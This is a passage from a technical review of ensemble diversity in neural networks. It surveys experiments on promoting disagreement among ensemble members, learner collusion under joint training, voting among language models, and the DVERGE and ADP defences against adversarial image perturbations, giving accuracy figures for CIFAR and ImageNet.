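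Members can also be too similar. *Asymmetric Duos* notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to reach nearly the same solution, so averaging them brings little improvement. An ensemble therefore needs some prediction diversity, but it was unclear whether networks trained from scratch would benefit from more than they get by chance.

### Encouraging disagreement in small and large networks

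Abe and colleagues addressed this question with 574 ensembles. They used CIFAR-10 and three harder image datasets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. Each ensemble had four members of the same design, except on ImageNet, where each had three. The small designs were ResNet-8 and LeNet, an early image network. The large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet-121.

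They trained the members together on the loss

average member loss + γ · D,

where D is a measure of the members' disagreement and γ sets its weight. At γ = 0 this is standard training. A negative γ encourages disagreement, because more of it then lowers the loss, and a positive γ discourages it. (One formula and one figure caption in the paper have the opposite sign, but the text and the results follow this convention.)

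Abe and colleagues tried four versions of D. The first was the Jensen gap, the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. The second was based on the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the correct class. The other two used the members' probabilities for all classes. Both measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. One compared each member with the average of the others, and the other compared all members at once.

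They counted an ensemble as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from that of standard ensembles by more than two standard errors. By this test, encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to a further 29%. The next table shows the number of ensembles in each group. (The paper's totals differ slightly from one table to another. One of them has 66 of 85 small-network ensembles improving, or 78%.)

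| Measure of disagreement | Small networks: better / no clear change / worse | Large networks: better / no clear change / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 8 / 23 |
| Variance for the correct class | 20 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 25 |
| Divergence of each member from the others | 10 / 2 / 11 | 1 / 12 / 18 |
| Divergence among all members | 16 / 3 / 1 | 7 / 10 / 17 |

The variance measure helped every small-network ensemble but harmed a larger share of large-network ensembles than any other measure did. A badly designed measure can't easily explain both results, which suggests that network size matters. The third measure is an exception, since it harmed small-network ensembles about as often as it helped them.

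Abe and colleagues tried a range of values for γ, but an engineer would keep only the one that worked best on validation data, so these percentages are not the odds an engineer would face. The percentages also depend on how many weak and strong settings were tried.

On ImageNet, they trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks using the Jensen gap. Accuracy was 71.49% with standard training, 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9. They didn't have enough computing power to repeat these runs and estimate the random variation, so the first drop, of 0.39 percentage points, may be due to chance. The second, of 1.33 points, is more convincing, and both are in the direction expected from the results on smaller datasets.

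Discouraging disagreement had roughly the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, but about three quarters of the large-network ones matched or beat standard ensembles. On ImageNet, a mild penalty on disagreement (γ = 0.1) gave 71.37% accuracy, almost the same as standard training. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the members' predictions vary less between training runs, as larger networks' predictions do, but they did not test this.

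They also varied size within one type of network, using a dataset of numerical descriptions of forest patches. For the largest networks, with eight layers of 1,024 units, encouraging disagreement at all made the ensembles worse. With 512 units per layer, moderate encouragement helped and stronger encouragement hurt. The smallest networks, with two layers of 32 units, improved at every level of encouragement tested. Network size thus seems to affect how much disagreement is useful, with no single point at which it stops helping.

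Their survey of published methods is consistent with these results. They list eleven methods and studies that trained members to differ using only the ordinary training data. Only two of these had higher reported accuracy than standard deep ensembles, one by less than 1% and the other by less than 2%. Several methods that used additional data did better.

Abe and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, and found the same pattern. But they ran no adversarial attacks, and they left out methods that diversify the members' internal features or gradients. The experiments therefore don't show whether an ensemble that lost clean accuracy became harder to attack. They also don't show that vulnerability diversity lowers clean accuracy, because all four measures train the members to predict differently only on clean inputs.

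### Which predictions the added disagreement changes

Extra disagreement would be harmless if it affected only images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. To test this, Abe and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the Jensen gap of an ensemble trained to disagree with whether a standard ensemble classified the image correctly. They call the standard ensemble's accuracy on a group of images the *counterfactual accuracy*, because it estimates how often the first ensemble would have been right without the encouragement to disagree.

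As Abe and colleagues encouraged members more strongly to predict differently, the images with the most disagreement were increasingly ones that the standard ensemble classified correctly. Counterfactual accuracy on these images would have been low if training had only separated shared mistakes. Most of the added disagreement therefore fell on images where the standard ensemble had no mistake to correct.

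This is partly expected. If a standard ensemble is right on 95% of images, even random disagreement would fall mostly on images it gets right. The test shows that the training methods are not selective enough to keep most of the disagreement off those images.

Disagreement also affected correct predictions in ResNet-8 ensembles and random forests, both of which benefit from diversity, so this alone can't explain why large networks do worse. The large networks' confidence also matters, because a probability near 1 has little room to rise.

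An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Large image classifiers therefore make many predictions that disagreement among ensemble members can only make worse.

A more direct test was to train large networks on squared error, which does not force their outputs to be probabilities and so lets the members' errors cancel. Encouraging members to disagree improved 12 of 16 such ensembles, as the explanation predicts.

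Label smoothing provides weaker evidence that overconfidence causes the harm from encouraging disagreement. This technique makes networks less confident by training them towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. It reduced the harm, but results still got worse as the encouragement increased. Overconfidence may be only part of the cause, or the smoothing may have been too mild to remove it.

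### Disagreement that cancels out

Jeffares and colleagues found another way that training for diversity can fail. Engineers usually train the members separately and average them afterwards, although they care about the loss of the average. Joint training seems better because it minimises that loss directly, by training all the members as one large model. It is equivalent to setting γ = −1 with the Jensen gap in Abe and colleagues' formula.

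Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and separate training on ImageNet for eight network designs. Separate training gave higher accuracy for all eight, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The table shows four of the designs.

| Network | Members | Accuracy, trained separately | Accuracy, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
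| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

They attribute this to *learner collusion*, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members both output 0.9. The ensemble's squared error is 0.01 and the spread is zero. If one member moves up to 1.4 and the other down to 0.4, the average and the ensemble's error stay the same, but the spread rises to 0.25 and the average member error rises from 0.01 to 0.26. The spread has increased even though the members have learned nothing different about the input. Joint training does not prevent this, because the shift leaves the loss it minimises unchanged.

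Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of collusion in ensembles trained on four regression datasets, moving gradually from separate to joint training.

- Close to full joint training, the spread on test data rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Subtracting from each member its constant offset from the ensemble's average output left the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but typically removed around half of the spread. That half consisted of members that were always too high or always too low compared with the others.
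- Leaving out some members at random greatly increased the error of jointly trained ensembles and had little effect on the others, as one would expect if the members depend on each other to cancel their shifts.

The shifts that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeated six times, the gap between training loss and test loss grew much larger with joint training than with separate training.

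Jeffares and colleagues prove that the loss has no lower limit when γ is below −1, so members can keep reducing it by moving further apart, even if their average does not improve. In most of their experiments, however, the collusion appeared only close to γ = −1, and they think partly joint training could still be useful. Collusion may therefore explain some of the damage that Abe and colleagues saw at strong settings such as γ = −0.9, but probably less of the damage at mild ones. Unlike the problem of confident predictions, collusion also occurs in regression.

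### Choosing different designs or stronger members

Combining networks of different designs but similar accuracy also produces prediction diversity, without changing the training. Abe and colleagues call this diversity "free" because no member has to become worse. In a second study, they used 304 independently trained networks, 206 on CIFAR-10 and 98 on ImageNet. They formed more than 1,000 mixed ensembles, usually by drawing four networks at random from the same performance band, and compared them with ensembles whose members all had the same design.

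The mixed ensembles were generally slightly better than ensembles of identical designs when the average member loss was the same. This comparison is less certain on ImageNet because there were only three ensembles of identical designs.

The strength of the members made a much larger difference. The best ensembles consisted of the best networks, even though those networks made nearly the same predictions. Older and weaker designs such as AlexNet disagreed much more, but their disagreement did not make up for their errors. The same pattern held on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise and other distortions, and on CINIC-10, a related collection of photographs.

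This pattern is partly arithmetic, because members with little error can't disagree much. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computing power that stronger networks usually need. The result is a reason not to choose a weaker network just because it is different, but an engineer choosing among equally good networks should still prefer different designs.

Random forests showed the opposite pattern. When Abe and colleagues trained forests of different depths on MNIST, the best forest was also the most diverse. Ensembles of ResNets improved with each increase in width and depth. At first their members also disagreed more, but beyond a certain size disagreement fell and the improvement came entirely from better members.

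For a simpler kind of classifier, the change came at about the size where a single model could fit its training data perfectly. The same may be true of the ResNets, but other constraints in their training made the turning point hard to identify.

*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reports higher accuracy alongside more disagreement between members. The method creates new members by adding noise to a network's weights and then training each copy independently. On CIFAR-10, the members disagreed slightly more often than those of a Snapshot Ensemble, which saves several members during one training run, and the paper credits the added diversity with improving accuracy. But the two methods also train their members differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. The result is also compatible with those on standard deep ensembles, since members taken from a single training run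 may be too similar to begin with.

### Ensembles of language models

Recent studies of language models have found similar limits. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined 31,900 combinations of two to four models drawn from a pool of 30, using multiple-choice exam questions and a test of common misconceptions. In every combination, another member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member got wrong. Yet among combinations of three, a majority vote beat the strongest member only 9.98% of the time. This rose to 18.71% when the study used separate questions to pick the strongest member.

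Beating the strongest member is harder than beating the average one, especially when the members differ widely in ability, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. The study also found that common measures of diversity mostly reflected ability. One measure, based on how often the members are right together, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their average error rate. After controlling for ability, the most stable remaining link was a modest one between more shared errors and smaller gains from voting. Kuncheva and Whitaker had found a similar role for shared errors in much simpler classifiers.

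*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that when a language model combined several answers, taking them all from one strong model gave better results on many benchmarks than taking them from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality. It also identified cases in which mixing models can help. The main result resembles Abe and colleagues' finding that stronger members matter more than different designs.

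The apparent benefit of different answers also depends on what they are compared with. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave a language model answers written by other models and asked it for a final answer. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher with answers from two different models than with one answer shown twice. But it was only 1.0 point higher than with one answer shown once, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent gain came from the harm done by repeating an answer. The two different answers lowered accuracy by 3.0 points compared with letting the model answer on its own, though this difference could also be due to chance.

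Kim then compared weaker and stronger sets of three models on 200 questions from another benchmark, FRAMES. The model that combined the answers scored 46.5% on its own, 41.5% with the weaker set's answers and 62.0% with the stronger set's. With only one answer from the stronger set, it scored 55.3% on average across the three models, so adding the other two answers raised its score by another 6.7 points.

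Different answers can therefore still help when the members are strong. But the stronger models were also allowed to reason and write at greater length, so the two sets differed in more than their models. Because the combining model can write an answer that none of the others gave, its results may not apply to ensembles that average probabilities.

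## Experiments that give members different weaknesses: DVERGE

Yang and colleagues developed DVERGE to change how members respond to perturbed images, whereas the training methods in the previous section changed how members answer ordinary ones. DVERGE finds the non-robust features that one member relies on and trains the other members not to rely on them. The goal was to block transfer attacks, which are a realistic threat because users often can't see a deployed system's parameters.

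### Isolating one member's weakness

DVERGE starts with two random training images: a source image xₛ with label yₛ, and a target image x with label y. Suppose the source shows a dog and the target shows a cat. The method changes the dog picture slightly until one member processes it much as it processes the cat picture. Yang and colleagues call this step *feature distillation*. For member i, the result is

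x′ᵢ = the image z that minimises ‖fᵢˡ(z) − fᵢˡ(x)‖², where no pixel value of z differs from xₛ by more than ε.

Here fᵢˡ(z) is the list of numbers that layer l of the network computes for image z. The search uses PGD with ten steps of size ε/10.

The new image still looks like a dog to a person, but the member computes nearly the same internal features for it as for the cat picture, so it tends to classify the image as a cat. The small changes therefore contain patterns that this member associates with cats and that people do not notice. The image is a kind of targeted adversarial example, made by imitating the features of a real cat picture instead of directly raising the probability of "cat".

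Ilyas and colleagues had trained a new network on similar pictures labelled "cat". DVERGE instead trains the other members on the picture with the label "dog", so that they learn to ignore the hidden cat patterns.

### From a measure of diversity to a training loss

For two members i and j, Yang and colleagues define vulnerability diversity as

d(fᵢ, fⱼ) = ½ · E[L(fᵢ; x′ⱼ, y) + L(fⱼ; x′ᵢ, y)],

where L(f; x, y) is the cross-entropy loss of member f on image x for label y. The average E runs over random source images, target images and layers. The first term tests member i on images distilled from member j, and the second does the reverse. If member j's cat patterns also make member i answer "cat", then member i has a low loss for that label, and the two members share a weakness. A high loss means that the patterns did not have this effect.

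The obvious way to use the measure is to train each member to minimise

E[L(fᵢ; x, y)] − α · (sum of d(fᵢ, fⱼ) over the other members j),

where α sets the weight on diversity. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a member could lower this total for ever by pushing the probability of "cat" closer and closer to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore rejected this version, because training might never settle. Jeffares and colleagues later found a similar problem with strong rewards for prediction diversity.

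The next table uses invented outputs to illustrate another drawback of the measure. Member A's input is a dog picture that contains member B's cat patterns.

| Member A's probabilities | Loss for "cat" (the diversity measure) | Loss for "dog" (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| cat 0.70, dog 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| cat 0.01, dog 0.05, ship 0.94 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| cat 0.01, dog 0.95 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

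The last two rows have the same diversity, although in one of them A wrongly answers "ship". Training A to answer "dog" solves both problems. The loss can't fall below zero, and it is low only when A gives the right answer. The revised loss is

E[L(fᵢ; x, y) + α · (sum of L(fᵢ; x′ⱼ, yₛ) over the other members j)].

Yang and colleagues then dropped the first term, which measures the loss on clean images. A distilled dog picture is close to the original, so learning to classify one helps with the other, and earlier work on adversarial training had managed without a clean term. The final loss for member i is

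E[sum of L(fᵢ; x′ⱼ, yₛ) over the other members j].

This loss does not reward different answers on clean images. All members learn the same correct label for each source image, so DVERGE aims only at vulnerability diversity. ADP, the method of Pang and colleagues, rewards different outputs. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) suggests that ADP's members each become good at some classes and weaker at others, while DVERGE has several members learn every example. The paper gives this difference as a possible reason why DVERGE did well on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while ADP was less robust on CIFAR-100.

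### The training procedure

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Train every member in the standard way on clean images.
2. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), pick one of the network's 20 layers at random for distillation.
3. For each batch of target images, draw a random batch of source images and distil a new version of them from every member.
4. Update each member once, using the images distilled from all the *other* members and the labels of the source images.
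5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all batches, then return to step 2 for the next epoch.

Step 1 gives the members useful features to distil. When Yang and colleagues skipped it and started from random weights, the ensemble was slightly less robust but still did better than ensembles trained with the other diversity methods they tested.

All the members change together during training, so the images distilled from them change too. If one member starts to use patterns that another relies on, the next images distilled from the other member will expose the overlap. An earlier method instead trains a single model on adversarial examples from several fixed models.

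DVERGE is slow to train. Training three small networks on one graphics card took 10.5 hours, compared with 1 hour for standard training, 2 for ADP and 11.5 for adversarial training. Each member learns from every other member, so there are 6 pairings with three members and 56 with eight. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shorter run might be enough, because the transfer rate between members falls early in training. *Towards Efficient and Robust Deep Neural Network Models* (Yang, 2022), the first author's dissertation, combines the same objective with methods for compressing networks.

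DVERGE and adversarial training both use adversarial examples, but adversarial training pushes a network away from non-robust features in general. In DVERGE, each member trains on attacks against other members, so it can lower its loss by relying on non-robust features that the others do not use.

It can also do so by learning robust features, and the loss does not favour either solution. In a larger DVERGE ensemble, each member has more weaknesses to avoid and fewer unused non-robust features to choose from, so the ensemble may partly resemble an adversarially trained one.

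### How Yang and colleagues tested the ensembles

Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the members' probabilities. They compared DVERGE with standard training, adversarial training, ADP, and GAL, which discourages the members' gradients from pointing in the same direction.

The perturbation budget used for distillation (the *training ε*) was 0.07 for ensembles of three members and 0.05 for ensembles of five and eight. Yang and colleagues chose these values because they gave the highest diversity and the lowest transfer rates. They used the recommended settings for ADP and GAL, so the comparison may favour DVERGE somewhat.

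The first test measured transfer between members. Each member was attacked with 50-step PGD from five random starts, at a budget of 0.03, on 1,000 test images that every member classified correctly. In the three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. For ADP the rate was 60–70%. In the GAL ensemble, it was more than 80% between two of the three members.

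The second test used transfer attacks from outside the ensemble. The surrogates were three separate ensembles of three, five and eight members, all with standard training. For each surrogate, Yang and colleagues ran five attacks, each with two loss functions. Three of the attacks were PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, from three random starts. The other two were designed to transfer well. One randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and the other gives extra weight to gradients that pass through a ResNet's shortcut connections.

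This produced 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 altered versions of each of 1,000 test images. An ensemble got credit for an image only if it classified all 30 versions correctly.

The table shows the results, averaged over three independent training runs. Each cell gives the figures for three, five and eight members.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack (ε = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% / 93.9% / 94.4% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
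| ADP | 92.8% / 93.2% / 93.4% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% / 91.1% / 92.4% | 39.8% / 33.3% / 21.7% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% / 91.9% / 91.1% | 51.0% / 55.0% / 65.0% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% / 78.6% / 79.4% | 73.2% / 73.8% / 74.9% |

DVERGE was the most robust of the diversity methods at every ensemble size, and the only one that became steadily more robust as members were added. Adding members did not protect the standard ensembles, because their members share weaknesses.

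DVERGE is more accurate than adversarial training against small perturbations, but its accuracy falls much faster as the perturbation budget grows. At a budget of 0.01, DVERGE kept 83.2–85.2% accuracy and adversarial training kept 76.3–78.2%. DVERGE's advantage there comes partly from its higher clean accuracy. At 0.07, DVERGE kept only 1.5–11.2%, while adversarial training kept 62.7–63.9%.

### How much clean accuracy DVERGE costs

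DVERGE's clean accuracy was lower than that of standard training by 2.6 percentage points with three members, 2.0 with five and 3.3 with eight. The DVERGE ensembles made between a third and three fifths more mistakes on ordinary images. With eight members, for example, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 8.9%. Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's clean accuracy as "comparable" to that of the other ensembles.

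DVERGE's clean accuracy was also 1.3 to 2.3 points lower than ADP's, though ADP gave no protection at a perturbation budget of 0.03. This ranking may not hold when the methods are combined with other components. *Two is Better than One* (2025) used the losses of several diversity methods inside its own defence for compressed networks. With ResNet-18 members, clean accuracy was 86.13% with DVERGE's loss, 85.30% with GAL's and 84.90% with ADP's.

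DVERGE lowered clean accuracy much less than adversarial training, which lowered it by 15.0 to 16.7 points in the same experiment. But ResNet-20 is a small network, and adversarial training needs a lot of capacity. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also found low clean accuracy, 75.96%, for a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, which used a larger network, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 7.9 points. DVERGE's advantage in clean accuracy may therefore be smaller for larger networks.

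DVERGE's loss of accuracy on clean images is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent enough. If an operator cares only about overall accuracy, DVERGE beats standard training once about 4–5% of images carry transfer attacks like those in the main test. Adversarial training beats DVERGE only once roughly 40–55% of images do. These break-even points follow from the table and would change with the attack budget, the type of attack and the harm done by each kind of mistake.

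The training ε controls much of the trade-off. The next table gives Yang and colleagues' results for different values of ε. Its figures differ slightly from those above, apparently because they come from single training runs.

| Members | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack (ε = 0.03) | White-box attack (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 92.9% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
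| 3 | 0.07 | 91.4% | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 92.3% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 91.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 90.2% | 66.5% | 42.3% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 91.3% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 91.1% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 71.3% | 52.4% |

All nine ensembles had lower clean accuracy than standard ensembles of the same size, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The ensemble with the smallest loss had 92.9% clean accuracy, but only 4.2% accuracy under transfer attack at the usual perturbation budget.

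The loss of clean accuracy grows unevenly, however. With three members, increasing the training ε from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy under transfer attack by 22.4. A further increase to 0.07 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by another 26.6. With eight members, the increase from 0.05 to 0.07 lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 7.7.

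The training ε matters because a larger budget makes the distilled images more misleading, so members that train on them have to change more. Yang and colleagues measured how misleading the images were by distilling them from one network with standard training and computing a second such network's loss for the correct label. The loss was 1.73 at a budget of 0.03, 3.30 at 0.05 and 4.74 at 0.07. A loss of 1.73 corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct class, and a loss of 4.74 to less than 1%.

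The table also shows that adding members lowers clean accuracy when the training ε stays the same. At ε = 0.05, accuracy fell from 92.7% with three members to 91.5% with five and 91.1% with eight. Across the three ε settings, going from three to eight members lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points. This pattern isn't visible in the main results because the three-member ensemble there used a larger training ε than the others.

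In standard ensembles, extra members normally help or at least do no harm. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers expected DVERGE to improve accuracy on ordinary images too, and asked Yang and colleagues whether members that rely on different cues would have this effect. The results suggest the opposite, at least for these small networks, because averaging did not make up for the accuracy the members lost.

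The experiment does not show why they lost accuracy. The members may have run out of equally good features, or ResNet-20 may be too small to learn them. A simpler possible explanation is that members never train on unaltered images after the first stage, and a larger training ε moves their training images further from the clean test images. Training with the clean term restored, or with larger networks, would help distinguish between these explanations.

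### Attackers who know more

The outside attacks in the main test used surrogates with standard training. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and trains surrogate ensembles with DVERGE, and a white-box attacker with full access to the defended ensemble. The table gives accuracy for three, five and eight members at two budgets.

| Attack on the DVERGE ensemble | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
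|---|---|---|
| Transfer, from standard surrogates | 83.2% / 83.8% / 85.2% | 51.0% / 55.0% / 65.0% |
| Transfer, from DVERGE surrogates | 75.4% / 77.2% / 77.7% | 23.8% / 26.7% / 32.0% |
| White-box | 37.4% / 47.7% / 56.5% | 2.2% / 5.2% / 10.7% |

An attacker who knew the training method but had no access to the ensemble's weights could halve its accuracy at a budget of 0.03. This is probably because a DVERGE ensemble still relies on many non-robust features, spread over its members. A second ensemble trained in the same way on the same data may spread these features differently but use mostly the same ones. An attack on the second ensemble has to mislead several of its members at once, and the resulting perturbation can also mislead several members of the first. Even so, DVERGE did better in this test than GAL, which kept 5.4–13.8%, and ADP, which kept less than 2%.

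The white-box results agree with the earlier argument that different weaknesses give only limited protection against someone who attacks all members together. At a perturbation size of 0.01, DVERGE was far more robust than a standard ensemble, which kept 1.1–2.8% accuracy. At 0.03, little of this advantage remained, while adversarially trained ensembles kept 48.2–48.9%. Yang and colleagues checked that their attacks had run long enough. Increasing the white-box steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

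All of these results are for CIFAR-10. *TRS* tested DVERGE on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, with a 50-step white-box PGD attack. DVERGE kept 11.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 2.0% at 0.02. It again did better than ADP and GAL, but all three offered little protection.

### Whether diversity explains the robustness

The low transfer rates and the higher robustness fit the theory that members with different weaknesses protect each other, but several details suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

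When Yang and colleagues increased the training ε for three members from 0.03 to 0.07, the transfer rate between members fell modestly, from 8–10% to 3–6%, but accuracy under transfer attacks from outside the ensemble rose from 4.2% to 53.2%. At the lower ε, the ensemble was almost defenceless against outside attacks even though its members seldom misclassified each other's adversarial examples.

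Low transfer between members is weak evidence of protection against other surrogates. An attack on one member mostly exploits the features that member uses. In the three-member ensemble with 3–6% transfer, such an attack would fool at least one of the other two members at most about 12% of the time. An attack crafted on an outside ensemble can exploit features that several of the defended members use, and under the strict scoring it gets 30 attempts.

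The results for the five-member ensembles suggest the same thing. In the one trained with an ε of 0.07, two members remained highly exposed to each other. Of the adversarial examples made on the second member, 79% fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made on the fourth fooled the second. Some pairs in the eight-member ensembles had the same problem, which Yang and colleagues could not explain. Even so, the five-member ensemble trained at 0.07 was more robust to outside attacks (66.5%) than the one trained at 0.05 (57.2%), in which transfer between most pairs was higher. But it was less robust to white-box attacks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the exposed pairs were the reason.

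One reviewer worried that this would make the method hard to tune. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the training ε from 0.05 to 0.07 improved white-box accuracy with three members but reduced it with eight, so no single value suited both. On larger datasets, searching for the right value could take a lot of computation.

An experiment on the layers used for distillation gives the clearest evidence for another cause. DVERGE normally picks a new layer at random in each epoch. Yang and colleagues trained four more ensembles of three members, each using one fixed layer for distillation, and compared them with the usual version.

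| Layer used for distillation | Transfer attack (ε = 0.03) | White-box attack (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first block (layer 7) | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| End of the second block (layer 13) | 50.2% | 36.5% |
| End of the third block (layer 19) | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Output (layer 20) | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Random in each epoch | 51.0% | 37.4% |

Ensembles that used the two deep layers, 19 and 20, had the lowest transfer rates between members but were the least robust, so vulnerability diversity cannot be the only cause of robustness. The shallow layers, 7 and 13, gave higher transfer rates but made each member harder to fool with attacks computed on that member. Yang and colleagues conclude that low transfer and the robustness of individual members both contribute, and that choosing layers at random gives some of each.

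They trained only one ensemble for each fixed layer, and DVERGE's results vary more between runs than those of the other methods, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. The gap of about 13 points or more between shallow and deep layers is less likely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues call this individual robustness surprising because DVERGE never attacks a member with its own adversarial examples. The robustness may arise because features that withstand perturbations aimed at every other member also tend to withstand some aimed at the member itself. Such features would be partly robust, and learning them could produce part of the drop in clean accuracy seen with adversarial training. Clean accuracy does fall as members are added, which fits this explanation, but no experiment here tests it.

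The effect is limited to small perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* tested three released DVERGE members at a budget of 8/255. PGD attacks on any one member fooled it completely, while the members stayed about 87% accurate on perturbations computed against the others. This independent test confirms that the members have different weaknesses and that none is robust on its own at the usual budget.

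### The accuracy of individual members

Another reviewer asked Yang and colleagues for the accuracy of each member, since the paper gave clean accuracy only for whole ensembles. The published tables still leave out the members' clean accuracy. These figures matter for prediction diversity because the difference between the members' accuracy and the ensemble's shows how much averaging helps on ordinary images. If each member scored 88% and the ensemble 91.3%, the members would be correcting many of each other's mistakes, whereas if each scored 91%, averaging would add almost nothing.

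The independent test allows a rough estimate of a single member's clean accuracy. A member that is about 87% accurate on perturbations computed against other members should be at least that accurate on clean images. If those perturbations turn 3–6% of its correct answers into errors, as the transfer rates suggest, its clean accuracy would be between 90% and 93%, close to the three-member ensemble's 91.3%.

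This would mean that averaging adds little, but the estimate is too rough to confirm it. The 87% is approximate, and the two experiments used different images. Yang and colleagues measured transfer only on images that every member classified correctly, which are probably easier than the rest. A member may lose more of its correct answers on harder images, and its clean accuracy would then be higher than estimated here.

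## Other diversity methods and their tests under stronger attacks

DVERGE lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and protected mainly against transfer attacks. Other methods define diversity differently, and outside researchers have tested whether their results follow the same pattern. The methods and tests below date from 2019 to 2021, so the scores do not represent the best defences available today.

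### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

Deep networks are usually right, so training them to make different errors tends to make them err more often. Pang and colleagues designed *adaptive diversity promoting* (ADP) to avoid this. It trains members to differ only in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Two members can both answer "cat" for a picture of a cat, while one ranks "dog" second and the other "ship".

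Pang and colleagues expected attacks to transfer less between members that favour different wrong classes. A successful attack changes a member's prediction to a wrong class, but a perturbation that makes one member predict "dog" may not have the same effect on the others.

To measure this diversity for one image, they remove the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and rescale the rest of the list to length 1. With the lists of all K members as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

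ED = det(MᵀM).

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. It is 0 if two members have the same list, and 1 if all the lists are at right angles. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The next table gives invented outputs for a picture of a cat. Both members always give "cat" 0.7.

| Member A, wrong classes | Member B, wrong classes | c | ED |
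|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0.3, ship 0 | dog 0.3, ship 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog 0.2, ship 0.1 | dog 0.1, ship 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| dog 0.3, ship 0 | dog 0, ship 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The ensemble gives "cat" 0.7 in every row, so this kind of diversity can rise without changing the ensemble's answer.

ADP trains all members together to minimise

(sum of the members' cross-entropy losses) − α · H(F) − β · log ED.

Here F is the ensemble's average output and H(F) is its entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly. Pang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5.

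The entropy term is necessary because ED ignores how large the wrong-class probabilities are. If both members in the last row gave "cat" 0.9997 and had only 0.0003 left for "dog" or "ship", ED would still be 1. The cross-entropy loss also pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, as in standard training, which leaves none to spread over the wrong classes.

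With the entropy term, the best probability p for the correct class satisfies

1/p = (α/K) · ln[p(L − 1)/(1 − p)],

where L is the number of classes. For three members, ten classes and α = 2, p is about 0.59. The nine wrong classes then divide evenly among the members. Each member gives about 0.14 to each of its own three wrong classes and nothing to the other six, so every wrong class averages about 0.05 in the ensemble. The division can change from one image to the next, which is why the method is called adaptive.

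Real networks only approximate this solution, but it shows that ADP favours much lower confidence than standard training does. The loss uses no perturbed images, so ADP is a form of prediction diversity, and any vulnerability diversity is a side effect.

### ADP in its designers' tests

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. The table gives their clean accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
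|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.5% | 93.2% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ADP | 90.5% | 93.4% | 3.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 64.3% | 69.7% | 5.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, ADP | 60.4% | 70.2% | 9.8 points |

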